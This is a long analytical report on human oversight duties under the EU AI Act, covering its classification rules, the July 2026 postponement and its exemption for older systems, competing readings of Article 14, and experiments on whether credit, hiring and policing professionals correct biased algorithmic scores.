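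The right under Article 86 applies even when software did not decide alone. The woman with the hospital stay could use it even if an underwriter had worked carefully on her application, in which case Article 22 of the GDPR would not help her. She could learn that the score counted heavily and that the four missed payments were the main reason. But Article 86 does not oblige the bank to listen to her reply or reconsider the refusal. For that she would need the Consumer Credit Directive or Article 22.

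The consumer federation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would rule out telling someone only that "an AI system assisted our staff". The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because the equivalent right in the GDPR overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can restrict it further. The right is most useful to people whose cases a human really did consider.

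### Predictive policing

Article 5(1)(d) bans one kind of predictive policing, the use of AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists the ban among nine prohibited practices and dates it to February 2025. The July postponement did not affect it.

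It is therefore crucial that facts linking a person to a crime come before the software's assessment. Suppose police ran software on the records of everyone in a town to list likely burglars by age, address and debts. An officer's review of the list would not make it lawful, because no facts connected anyone on it with a burglary. If detectives already had phone records that placed three men at a break-in, they could use software to help assess those three.

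It is harder to say whether the Act bans a tool like Durham's. The people it rated were already in custody on suspicion of an offence, and it relied chiefly on their past offences, which the police can verify. But it predicted future crimes, whereas the exception concerns a person's involvement in a crime that the facts already point to. Annex III suggests that some tools of this kind are lawful, because it lists as high-risk those that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" by profiling. A police force in the EU using such a tool would probably have to meet the high-risk duties, and would be safest if its officers examined the evidence before looking at the rating.

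Annex III also covers police software that profiles people during investigations, works as a lie detector, evaluates evidence or assesses who may become a victim of crime. If a tool underestimates the threat to a woman who has reported a violent partner, officers who rely on it too heavily may withhold protection that could save her life.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to most crime maps. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the Act. In the chapter on Annex III, the Commission says that the police categories for assessing or profiling people do not cover the analysis of locations. On this reading, a system that ranks street corners by expected burglaries without profiling anyone would not be high-risk. Its provider would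 have no duty under Article 14, and the police would not have to assess its effects on residents' rights. This reading follows the wording of Annex III, which refers to people, but it leaves out the residents whom officers stop because the software's ranking led to a patrol on their street.

### Credit and diagnosis

For lending, Annex III lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score. The draft guidelines apply this to a scoring agency even when another company uses the score to decide, so an agency like SCHUFA could not escape by saying that the bank has the last word. They also set some limits that borrowers may find surprising:

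- A tool that only sets the interest rate is not high-risk, even if it uses data from a credit assessment, unless the provider combines both functions in one system.
- Loans for travel or leisure and premium credit cards do not count as essential services, so a system used only for them is not high-risk.
- Software whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is exempt, even if its output may feed into the credit assessment.

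The fraud exemption could do the most harm. If a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged, she may lose the loan just as she would for a low credit score, but the Act would not require anyone to oversee the tool.

Diagnostic software can be high-risk under a different rule, Article 6(1). The European Commission explains that an AI system is high-risk under this article if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical device law is one of these laws and generally requires such an assessment for software that informs a diagnosis, so a program that marks suspicious regions on a mammogram is normally high-risk.

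Under this route, the patient has fewer rights than the borrower. Articles 27 and 86 apply only to systems listed in Annex III, and so does the deployer's duty to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If software contributes to a missed tumour, the patient cannot use Article 86 to ask what part it played, and must rely on medical or data protection law. Emergency triage software is an exception, because Annex III lists it.

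The Commission may also limit the oversight duty itself for medical software. The July amendments require it to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people at least as well as particular requirements of the Act. Article 14 is among the requirements it may then limit, but Article 26 is not, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the software.

### Whether a human reviewer changes the classification

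Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act gives companies little reason to add a token reviewer. According to the draft guidelines, classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a person does not change that purpose. A credit-scoring system is high-risk whether software issues the refusal automatically or an underwriter considers the decision carefully first.

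The human role can matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds for exemption:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
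- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

These exceptions are narrow under the draft guidelines. Software that sorts visa documents into folders performs a procedural task, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond that. A tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory unless it also recommends an outcome. Software that checks an official's decision and offers a substantially different one is not "improving" it. A provider also can't qualify by splitting a scoring system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influences the decision.

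A system that profiles people cannot be exempt under Article 6(3), which rules out the exemption in most lending and policing cases. Credit scoring is profiling, so it cannot be exempt however carefully an underwriter reviews the score. The profiling rule can also apply to tools that check the human reviewers. Software that only examines completed decisions to see whether a bank's underwriters reverse refusals more often for majority applicants than for minority ones could be exempt. But the Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a tool that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while looking for inconsistent hiring decisions, and treat this as profiling the recruiters. A bank's tool that rated individual underwriters in the same way could not use the exemption.

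Providers themselves decide whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the documentation. The July amendments removed the short summary of those reasons from the database entry, so an outsider who suspects that a provider has wrongly exempted its system now has less information to check.

### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

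The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start.

| System | Duties apply from | Same design already on the market or in use before that date |
|---|---|---|
| Police risk score | 2 December 2027 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
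| Private lender's credit model | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Diagnostic software | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly; if intended for public authorities, must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The original Act also exempted older systems, but with a cut-off of August 2026, the date still given in the European Commission's May draft. The July law moves the cut-off with the postponed duties, giving companies 16 more months to bring credit and police systems to market under the exemption, and two more years for diagnostic software. The exemption also covers later copies of a system, as long as the design stays the same. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a scoring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that model, unchanged, in 2029 without meeting Article 14.

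This gives providers a reason to release systems just before the deadline and then avoid changing them. A company that wanted to add a screen showing underwriters the reasons for each score might hesitate, in case this counted as a significant change and triggered every other duty. Two people refused loans on the same day in 2030 could also have different protection, depending on when each bank's software first went on sale.

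Postponement is defensible because companies cannot easily build to standards that do not exist yet, and withdrawing diagnostic software that works well could harm patients. These reasons justify giving companies more time, but they do not explain why a police force must bring an old system into line by 2030 while a private lender may never have to. A final deadline for everyone would have given companies time to adapt without leaving some borrowers unprotected indefinitely.

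The postponement also weakens the right to an explanation under Article 86. The July law defers the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A borrower would be unwise to rely on it before then. Even afterwards, a bank with an older model could argue that the exemption for older systems covers Article 86 too, because it excludes them from the whole Act and not just the design rules.

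## How the human oversight duty is read, and where readings differ

No company has had to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act yet, so lawyers and regulators are still arguing mainly from its wording. The bank that gives one underwriter 240 refusals a day to check could defend that arrangement under some readings, but under others the bank or its software supplier would be breaking the law.

### Whether "effectively" promises a result

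Article 14 requires that people *can* effectively oversee a high-risk system, and paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be *enabled* to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of enforceable penalties, reads this as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present.

The opposing reading relies on the word "effectively" and on paragraph 2, which gives oversight the aim of preventing or minimising risks. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that effectiveness is the legal standard, and that a duty of effective oversight means nothing if nobody assesses whether measures against over-reliance on AI worked. Baum and Laux include a result in their definition of an overseer, who must be prepared and positioned to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

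Suppose 24 of the 240 refusals are mistakes. The underwriter corrects three of them, but also lends to five applicants who cannot afford the repayments. She had the power to intervene, which is all the capability reading requires, but she added more errors than she removed. In practice, a regulator could rarely obtain such figures for refused applicants. Baum and Laux also concede that nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough".

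The wording best supports a reading between these two. Paragraph 2 states an aim, not a guarantee, and a provider cannot control what a bank's staff do with its software. But an ability that trained people cannot use in ordinary working conditions is hardly effective. A provider should therefore have to show that competent overseers following its instructions catch a worthwhile share of the mistakes, but should not be liable for each one they miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between testing compliance with simple checklists, which may not work, and with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources.

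Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. The chapter organises the requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, her understanding of the system and her working environment. The underwriter could have full authority and understand the model well, and still fail because she has two minutes per file. The bank is mostly responsible for her working environment under Article 26, so the oversight could be ineffective even if the provider met its own duty. Fink describes officials who are formally accountable for decisions, but lack the time or understanding to influence them, as set up for failure.

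Fink also distinguishes roles concerned with outputs, process and accountability, which roughly correspond to catching errors, giving a hearing and assigning responsibility. "Effective" means something different for each role. Fink thinks people are not very good at checking outputs, but better at hearing the person affected. Paragraph 2 is about reducing risks, which fits checking outputs best, so the Act relies heavily on a task that people tend to do badly.

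Under either reading, someone has to prove what happened. A log might show that the underwriter opened a file at 10:02 and confirmed the refusal at 10:04. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), such a log may satisfy part of the Act's separate record-keeping duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. To show that, the record has to connect the event to the question she was deciding. For example, the bank might record whether her screen showed the dates of the four missed payments, which could have prompted her to ask about them.

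### What it means to "remain aware" of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. The European Parliament had referred to experiments and warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final Act does not explain why lawmakers singled out this bias.

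A provider could read the duty narrowly and only put a warning in the manual. The word "aware" supports this reading, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will adopt it. They object that knowing about a bias does not necessarily lead someone to correct for it. The underwriter may know all about automation bias and still confirm every refusal at the end of a long day. Cutting her workload from 240 files to 60 might help more, even if it made her no more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if awareness is not enough, the word "effectively" obliges providers to take proportionate measures that evidence shows to work.

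The provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the bank decides how many files the underwriter gets, how it trains her and whether it holds her accountable for results. Yet Article 14 places the duty on the provider, and Article 26, which lists the bank's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier read the two articles together, so that the training and support a bank must give its overseers include measures against the bias. *Accountable AI* also disputes the view that Article 14 concerns only developers. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading is sensible, but a bank facing a fine could reply that lawmakers named the bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, likewise finds the Act unclear about the duties of those who use AI.

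Correcting overreliance on AI can also lead people to reject sound outputs. A provider anxious to comply could attach a message to every score saying that it may be wrong, which might lead underwriters to reject sound scores. Those mistakes would harm the bank and some applicants, but not the provider. In a hospital, a radiologist who has learned to distrust the software might dismiss a correct alert and miss a tumour. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate such errors because they at least leave the decision with a human. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2, since the patient's health suffers whether the radiologist trusts the software too much or too little.

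Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. A single bad decision seldom proves bias, because bias usually shows up only in a pattern of decisions, and recreating the bank's arrangement in an experiment would probably be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine what overseers were told and check the timestamps for signs of inattention.

The experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a provider states that women should be selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. From ten women and ten men, the software picks three women and four men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer sees this and lets the list stand. She may have deferred to the machine, or she may have judged that a difference of one person among so few candidates proves nothing. The provider's 80%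 rule does not settle which decision was right, because EU equality law relies more on context than on fixed ratios.

Some patients may find it easier to prove their case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026. The directive creates rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective and caused the harm, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it covers losses such as injury and damage to property, so it would not help someone who lost a job or a loan.

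A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a way to test oversight despite the lack of a known right answer. The provider builds a "forced error" mode into the system, which the deployer switches on only in a test environment. The system then produces deliberate errors, such as proposing an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the deployer checks whether the doctor rejects the dose and gives the correct one. Because the testers planted the error, what the doctor should have done is not in dispute. However, the result shows only how vigilant she was during the test, and she may be less vigilant in ordinary work.

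### Whether Article 14 demands more than Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. Baum and Laux argue that, on its wording, it depends on whether a human was part of the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether the human was effective. They therefore disagree that having a person sign every decision is the strongest protection available.

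Suppose the bank no longer requires a signature on each refusal. Its underwriter watches the queue and picks out 20 doubtful refusals a day, which gives her 24 minutes for each instead of two. She can read each applicant's bank statements and phone the applicant. If she picks well, she may help more people than she did by signing all 240. But nobody reads the other 220 refusals before they go out, and the woman who missed four payments during her hospital stay benefits only if the underwriter notices something in her file.

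The argument is less persuasive against Article 22 as regulators and courts apply it, because they already disregard token human review. The 220 unread refusals would also be solely automated decisions, however well the underwriter monitored the queue, so those applicants would have rights under Article 22 that Article 14 does not give them.

Complying with either the AI Act or the GDPR does not guarantee compliance with the other. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier think this no longer follows after *SCHUFA*, in which the CJEU looked at how strongly lenders relied on a score. Even if a provider designs its software well and a bank trains its underwriters, Article 22 can apply if the underwriters still refuse almost everyone with a low score. Laux and Ruschemeier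 also doubt that SCHUFA's scoring system counts as AI under the AI Act. If it doesn't, it would fall under Article 22 but not under Article 14 of the Act.

Tristan Radtke is more optimistic in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the two approaches may work well together if overseers have tools that are effective in practice. For example, a bank could have one employee monitor the whole queue and another reconsider any refusal that an applicant contests.

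Giving both jobs to the same person is riskier. An underwriter who must sign every refusal is part of the process she is supposed to oversee, and her own queue grows if she stops to question the model. Baum and Laux recommend that someone outside the process review patterns across many decisions. They also suggest that the software show the underwriter where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

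### Fairness to the person or safety of the product

Much of the AI Act follows EU product safety law, which regulates makers of products and accepts a certain level of risk. Laux and Ruschemeier contrast this with fundamental rights protection, which relies on assessing whether an interference with someone's rights is proportionate. A credit model that wrongly refuses two in every hundred applicants might be an acceptable product, but that error rate would not justify refusing one of them because of her ethnicity.

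The structure of Article 14 favours the product safety reading. The Article is mainly about design, adjusts oversight to the level of risk, and gives the applicant no claim. But paragraph 2 expressly includes risks to fundamental rights. In the introduction to the volume by Raue and colleagues, Antje von Ungern-Sternberg points out that EU laws must be interpreted in line with fundamental rights even if the laws never mention them. The case is stronger for the AI Act, which mentions fundamental rights repeatedly and lists their protection among its purposes.

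Corrêa and colleagues connect oversight with three kinds of fairness: freedom from discrimination, accountability and empathy. The Act supports the first much better than the others. It mentions fairness only five times and defines it only in recital 27 of the preamble, which refers to equal access, gender equality and the avoidance of discriminatory effects. The Act leaves liability to other laws, and Article 14 does not require an overseer to listen to the applicant. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly achieves the fairness they hope for.

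One reason they give is that the provider chooses the oversight measures before sale, when it may know little about the people a particular bank serves. The bank knows them better, but the Act largely leaves it to carry out the provider's measures and does not require the two to design them together. For example, a bank may want its underwriters to judge each file before they see the score, but it cannot arrange this if the provider's screen always shows the score first. The provider must monitor its product after sale and may learn of the problem then, but the bank will already have refused some applicants. Corrêa and colleagues therefore want providers and deployers to agree on oversight measures before a system is first used, and want providers to build interfaces that deployers can adjust.

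They also fault the Act for considering only the benefits of transparency. Research they cite has found that people often treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without thinking the explanation through. An underwriter who reads "four missed payments" may feel that she has the answer and never ask why the applicant missed them. The Act also does not specify how much time the overseer must have. Corrêa and colleagues accept that one fixed minimum would not suit every sector, but think lawmakers could have required enough time to oversee the system in question.

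Von Ungern-Sternberg goes beyond oversight and assumes that fundamental rights reserve some tasks for people, such as communicating with the parties as a judge in a courtroom. The introduction where this appears only suggests the idea and does not develop an argument for it. If this is right, even perfect human oversight would not make a machine judge lawful.

On balance, Article 14 is best read as protecting people's rights by regulating a product. Oversight has to address discrimination as well as technical faults, because paragraph 2 covers both.

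### Systems that act faster than people can review

The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves, may leave no time to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring the form of oversight to be decided case by case while the agent is running. It concluded in April that no existing technical infrastructure could enforce this.

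Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people do much of the overseeing before the agent starts. The person responsible writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agent works within that agenda, and afterwards the person reads the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, then revises the agenda before the next round.

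One example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she would gain nothing from the agent, but if she only checked overall figures periodically, she could miss what matters to her. Each decision to decline a meeting may be reasonable, yet together these refusals may cut a student off from supervision. A good agenda would include her commitment to her students, and she would check the agent's decisions as a whole against it.

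A lender could use the same method for an agent that collects documents, questions applicants and decides on loans. The agenda might forbid the agent to use postcodes and require it to refer applicants to an underwriter if they give a reason for missed payments. The woman with the hospital stay would then reach a person, even though nobody had foreseen her circumstances.

Baum and colleagues consider their proposal arguably compatible with Article 14. The article supports this reading by requiring oversight measures to suit the system's autonomy and context, and by requiring overseers to have the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". But it also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use and override it "in any particular situation", which an agenda written in advance cannot ensure by itself. Baum and colleagues reply that setting an agenda complements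 live intervention by specifying when a person must step in. This is a good answer if the hand-over conditions identify the right cases. The reference to autonomy may also count against the proposal, since a more autonomous system could need more oversight. In its guide, AESIA similarly calls for more demanding checks and governance where people are less able to oversee a system.

Baum and colleagues also want to avoid gaps in responsibility. Whoever sets the agenda must answer for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she was not at fault. Answering here means giving reasons, and she may have a good justification or excuse. If she wrote the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results, she may deserve blame as well. If the system could not put a sound agenda into practice, the provider must answer too.

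They admit that a company could keep tidy agendas and inspection records without really controlling anything, and that luck still plays a part because an agenda may miss the consideration that turns out to matter. Another difficulty is that the harm in their example can often be repaired. The head of a research group can apologise to a neglected student and arrange a meeting, but a wrongly detained suspect cannot get back her night in a cell. For decisions such as detention, the agenda would have to require a person's approval before the agent acts, which gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

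### Who will settle the readings

Technical standards will probably influence companies first. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including one on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it complies with the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

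The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The standards bodies originally planned one document for logging, transparency and human oversight, but the version CEN-CENELEC put out for comment in May covers only logging (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Human oversight is now in a separate Part 3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, lists a draft of that part dated September 2026. The draft applies to every sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), links the document to the AI Act but does not mark it as harmonised, so following it does not yet give organisations the presumption of conformity.

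Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with new findings instead of copying the same warning into every manual. Laux and Ruschemeier would like this to apply to deployers too, but a standard written mainly for providers may not affect the bank's staffing.

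AESIA's non-binding guide offers advice until the standards are ready. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, even when there are many, and advises against a human on the loop. Its apparent disagreement with Baum and Laux is partly about terms, because AESIA uses "on the loop" for review after the system has acted, while Baum and Laux also use it for a person who can stop a refusal before it goes out. They still differ over the underwriter. AESIA would normally have her validate all 240 refusals, whereas Baum and Laux allow that she might protect applicants better by monitoring the queue.

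Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. Such guidelines do not bind courts, but Corrêa and colleagues hope they will address matters the Act leaves open, such as the overseer's time and cooperation between provider and deployer.

The CJEU has the final say on what Article 14 means. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them. Companies may wait years for its view. The *SCHUFA* ruling came about five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply, and at that pace the first judgment on Article 14 would come in mid-2033. Laux and Ruschemeier expect expert evidence from psychologists to be crucial in such a case, because the CJEU does little fact-finding itself. In past cases involving uncertain science, the court has considered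 the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

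## Experiments on whether people correct wrong or unfair scores

Psychologists advising a court on Article 14 could already draw on many experiments in which people check a machine's scores. Typically, researchers randomly choose who sees a score and who decides similar cases without it, so any consistent difference between the groups comes from the score. Researchers can also pick cases whose outcomes they know, so they have the right answer, which a court will often lack. People in these experiments often departed from the score, but they seldom removed its bias.

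### Lending and hiring in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to the bank and its underwriter, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. The stand-in for a job was adding up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. The stand-in for a loan was 100 units of play money (worth €4.30), which an investment turned into 300, and each applicant then decided how much to repay. On average, applicants completed 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

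The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They graded men much higher than women, and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. Of them, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic that the model used. The researchers warned the group that saw the generic AI's grades that relying on that AI might lead them to discriminate.

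Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair and generic AIs equally often and rated them equally fair, despite the warning. This supports doubts about whether making overseers aware of a problem is enough to make them correct it. But everyone with the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without it.

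| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by applicants whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Units repaid by applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by applicants whom HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and having an AI did not improve their results. They would have earned more by following it every time. That advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on new applicants.

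The grades still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they tended to choose women over comparable men, and this tendency disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, reports that participants discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. In one chapter of the longer report, however, the generic AI reduced discrimination against men, and reversed it among male participants. In both accounts, the generic AI shifted choices towards men.

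The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. German participants who used the fair AI still favoured Germans. Leaving nationality out of the model kept it from affecting the grades, but participants could still see it in the applicant's profile.

### Why rejecting advice did not remove the bias

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because they so often turned down advice that would have earned them more. The participants did lose earnings this way, but people can reject advice without objecting to machines, and no group in the experiment received the same grades from a human expert for comparison. Participants also never learned how their chosen applicants had performed, so they could not discover that the AI did better than they did.

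These people rejected much of the advice but were still influenced by its bias. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a banker looks at 100 pairs, each consisting of a man and an equally qualified woman, and would lend to the woman in 55 of them if left alone. The software recommends the man every time. The banker takes its advice in 20 pairs and decides the other 80 as she would have done anyway, choosing the woman in 44 of them. Eleven women therefore lose a loan because of the software, even though the 44% override rate in her records looks like vigorous oversight.

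Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with their own preferences, but the evidence for this is mixed. The generic AI favoured men, and it influenced male participants more than female ones. However, participants had stated beforehand which kinds of applicants they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. If people had mainly taken the advice that suited them, their preferences should have mattered more in the generic group. Most of the results fit the simpler explanation that people kept their original preferences and the grades changed their choices a little.

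The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy, and one said that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". The experiment involved no employer, so loyalty to one can hardly explain its results. In a real bank, though, such loyalty could make an underwriter even less likely to challenge a score that is unfair but profitable. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission team's own summary, says professionals often put company interests before fairness.

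Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They thought they were better than software at judging an applicant's circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. One banker said staff could already depart from a recommendation if they had a good reason, such as having spoken to the customer and found them credible.

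Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations tell overseers when and how to override, make them explain their overrides, and check final decisions for bias. Requiring an explanation only for overrides makes agreeing with the software the easier choice, so a bank would also need to ask underwriters for their reasons in a sample of cases where they agreed.

### Risk scores and race

An earlier American experiment measured more precisely how much a score changes people's estimates. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 people who had been arrested and then released before trial, and estimated how likely each person was to be rearrested or miss their court date. About half the participants also saw a score from a model that used age, type of offence and criminal history. The profiles stated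 each person's race, which the model did not use.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped people predict more accurately, but they would have done better still by copying it. They also judged their own performance poorly, and those who felt more confident tended to predict less accurately.

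To measure the score's influence, Green and Chen compared the average predictions of people who saw it and people who didn't. If *c* is the average prediction without the score, *t* the average with it and *r* the score, the influence is (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*). For example, if people put a defendant's risk at 30% without the score and at 42% after seeing a score of 50%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

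When the score was lower than participants' own estimate, it influenced them equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white ones (22%).

The effect was smaller than these relative figures suggest. When the score raised people's predictions, the increase was about 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. Showing people the score also achieved a similar share of the possible reduction in false positives for both groups. But an extra percentage point or so can still matter to someone close to the line between release and detention.

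Some of this gap could have arisen without participants thinking about race. They tended to go above the score for people with more past arrests and convictions, which the score had already counted, and Black defendants in the sample had more of both on average. A custody officer who treats a suspect rated "high" as slightly riskier still because of a long record would be making the same mistake of counting the record twice.

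Other online experiments have given mixed results. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that Dressel and Farid found that race did not influence people's predictions of reoffending. But their participants saw no score, so this finding may not conflict with results from experiments that showed one.

### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people treat an algorithm's advice differently from the same advice from a human expert. Participants made decisions about school teachers' jobs using a prediction from one of these two sources, while other information contradicted it.

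In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to defer to the algorithm than to the expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also found that people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This suggests that people were influenced by prejudice about teachers rather than by a special trust in computers.

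The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such preference for stereotypical advice. It ran soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but hard to verify without a comparable group of officials from before the scandal. The evidence for selective deference in these experiments therefore comes from ordinary citizens, not officials. Police officers may behave differently, since Gaudeul and colleagues cite an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which officers followed AI advice more readily when it matched their professional intuition.

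The more recent *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) found much heavier reliance on AI. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés using simulated AI recommendations, whose racial bias they modelled on measurements of real systems. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

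The candidates in that experiment were about equally well qualified, so a recommendation could easily settle the choice between them. This probably helps to explain the contrast with the 55% in the Commission's study, where applicants differed visibly in income, education and interview score, and the professionals had stated their preferences before they saw any grades. The same underwriter could ignore the score when she has a firm opinion about an applicant and defer to it when she is undecided.

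### When people do better with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making a decision. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

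Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task can usually tell which of the AI's suggestions to ignore, but those who are worse at it than the AI often override it in the wrong places.

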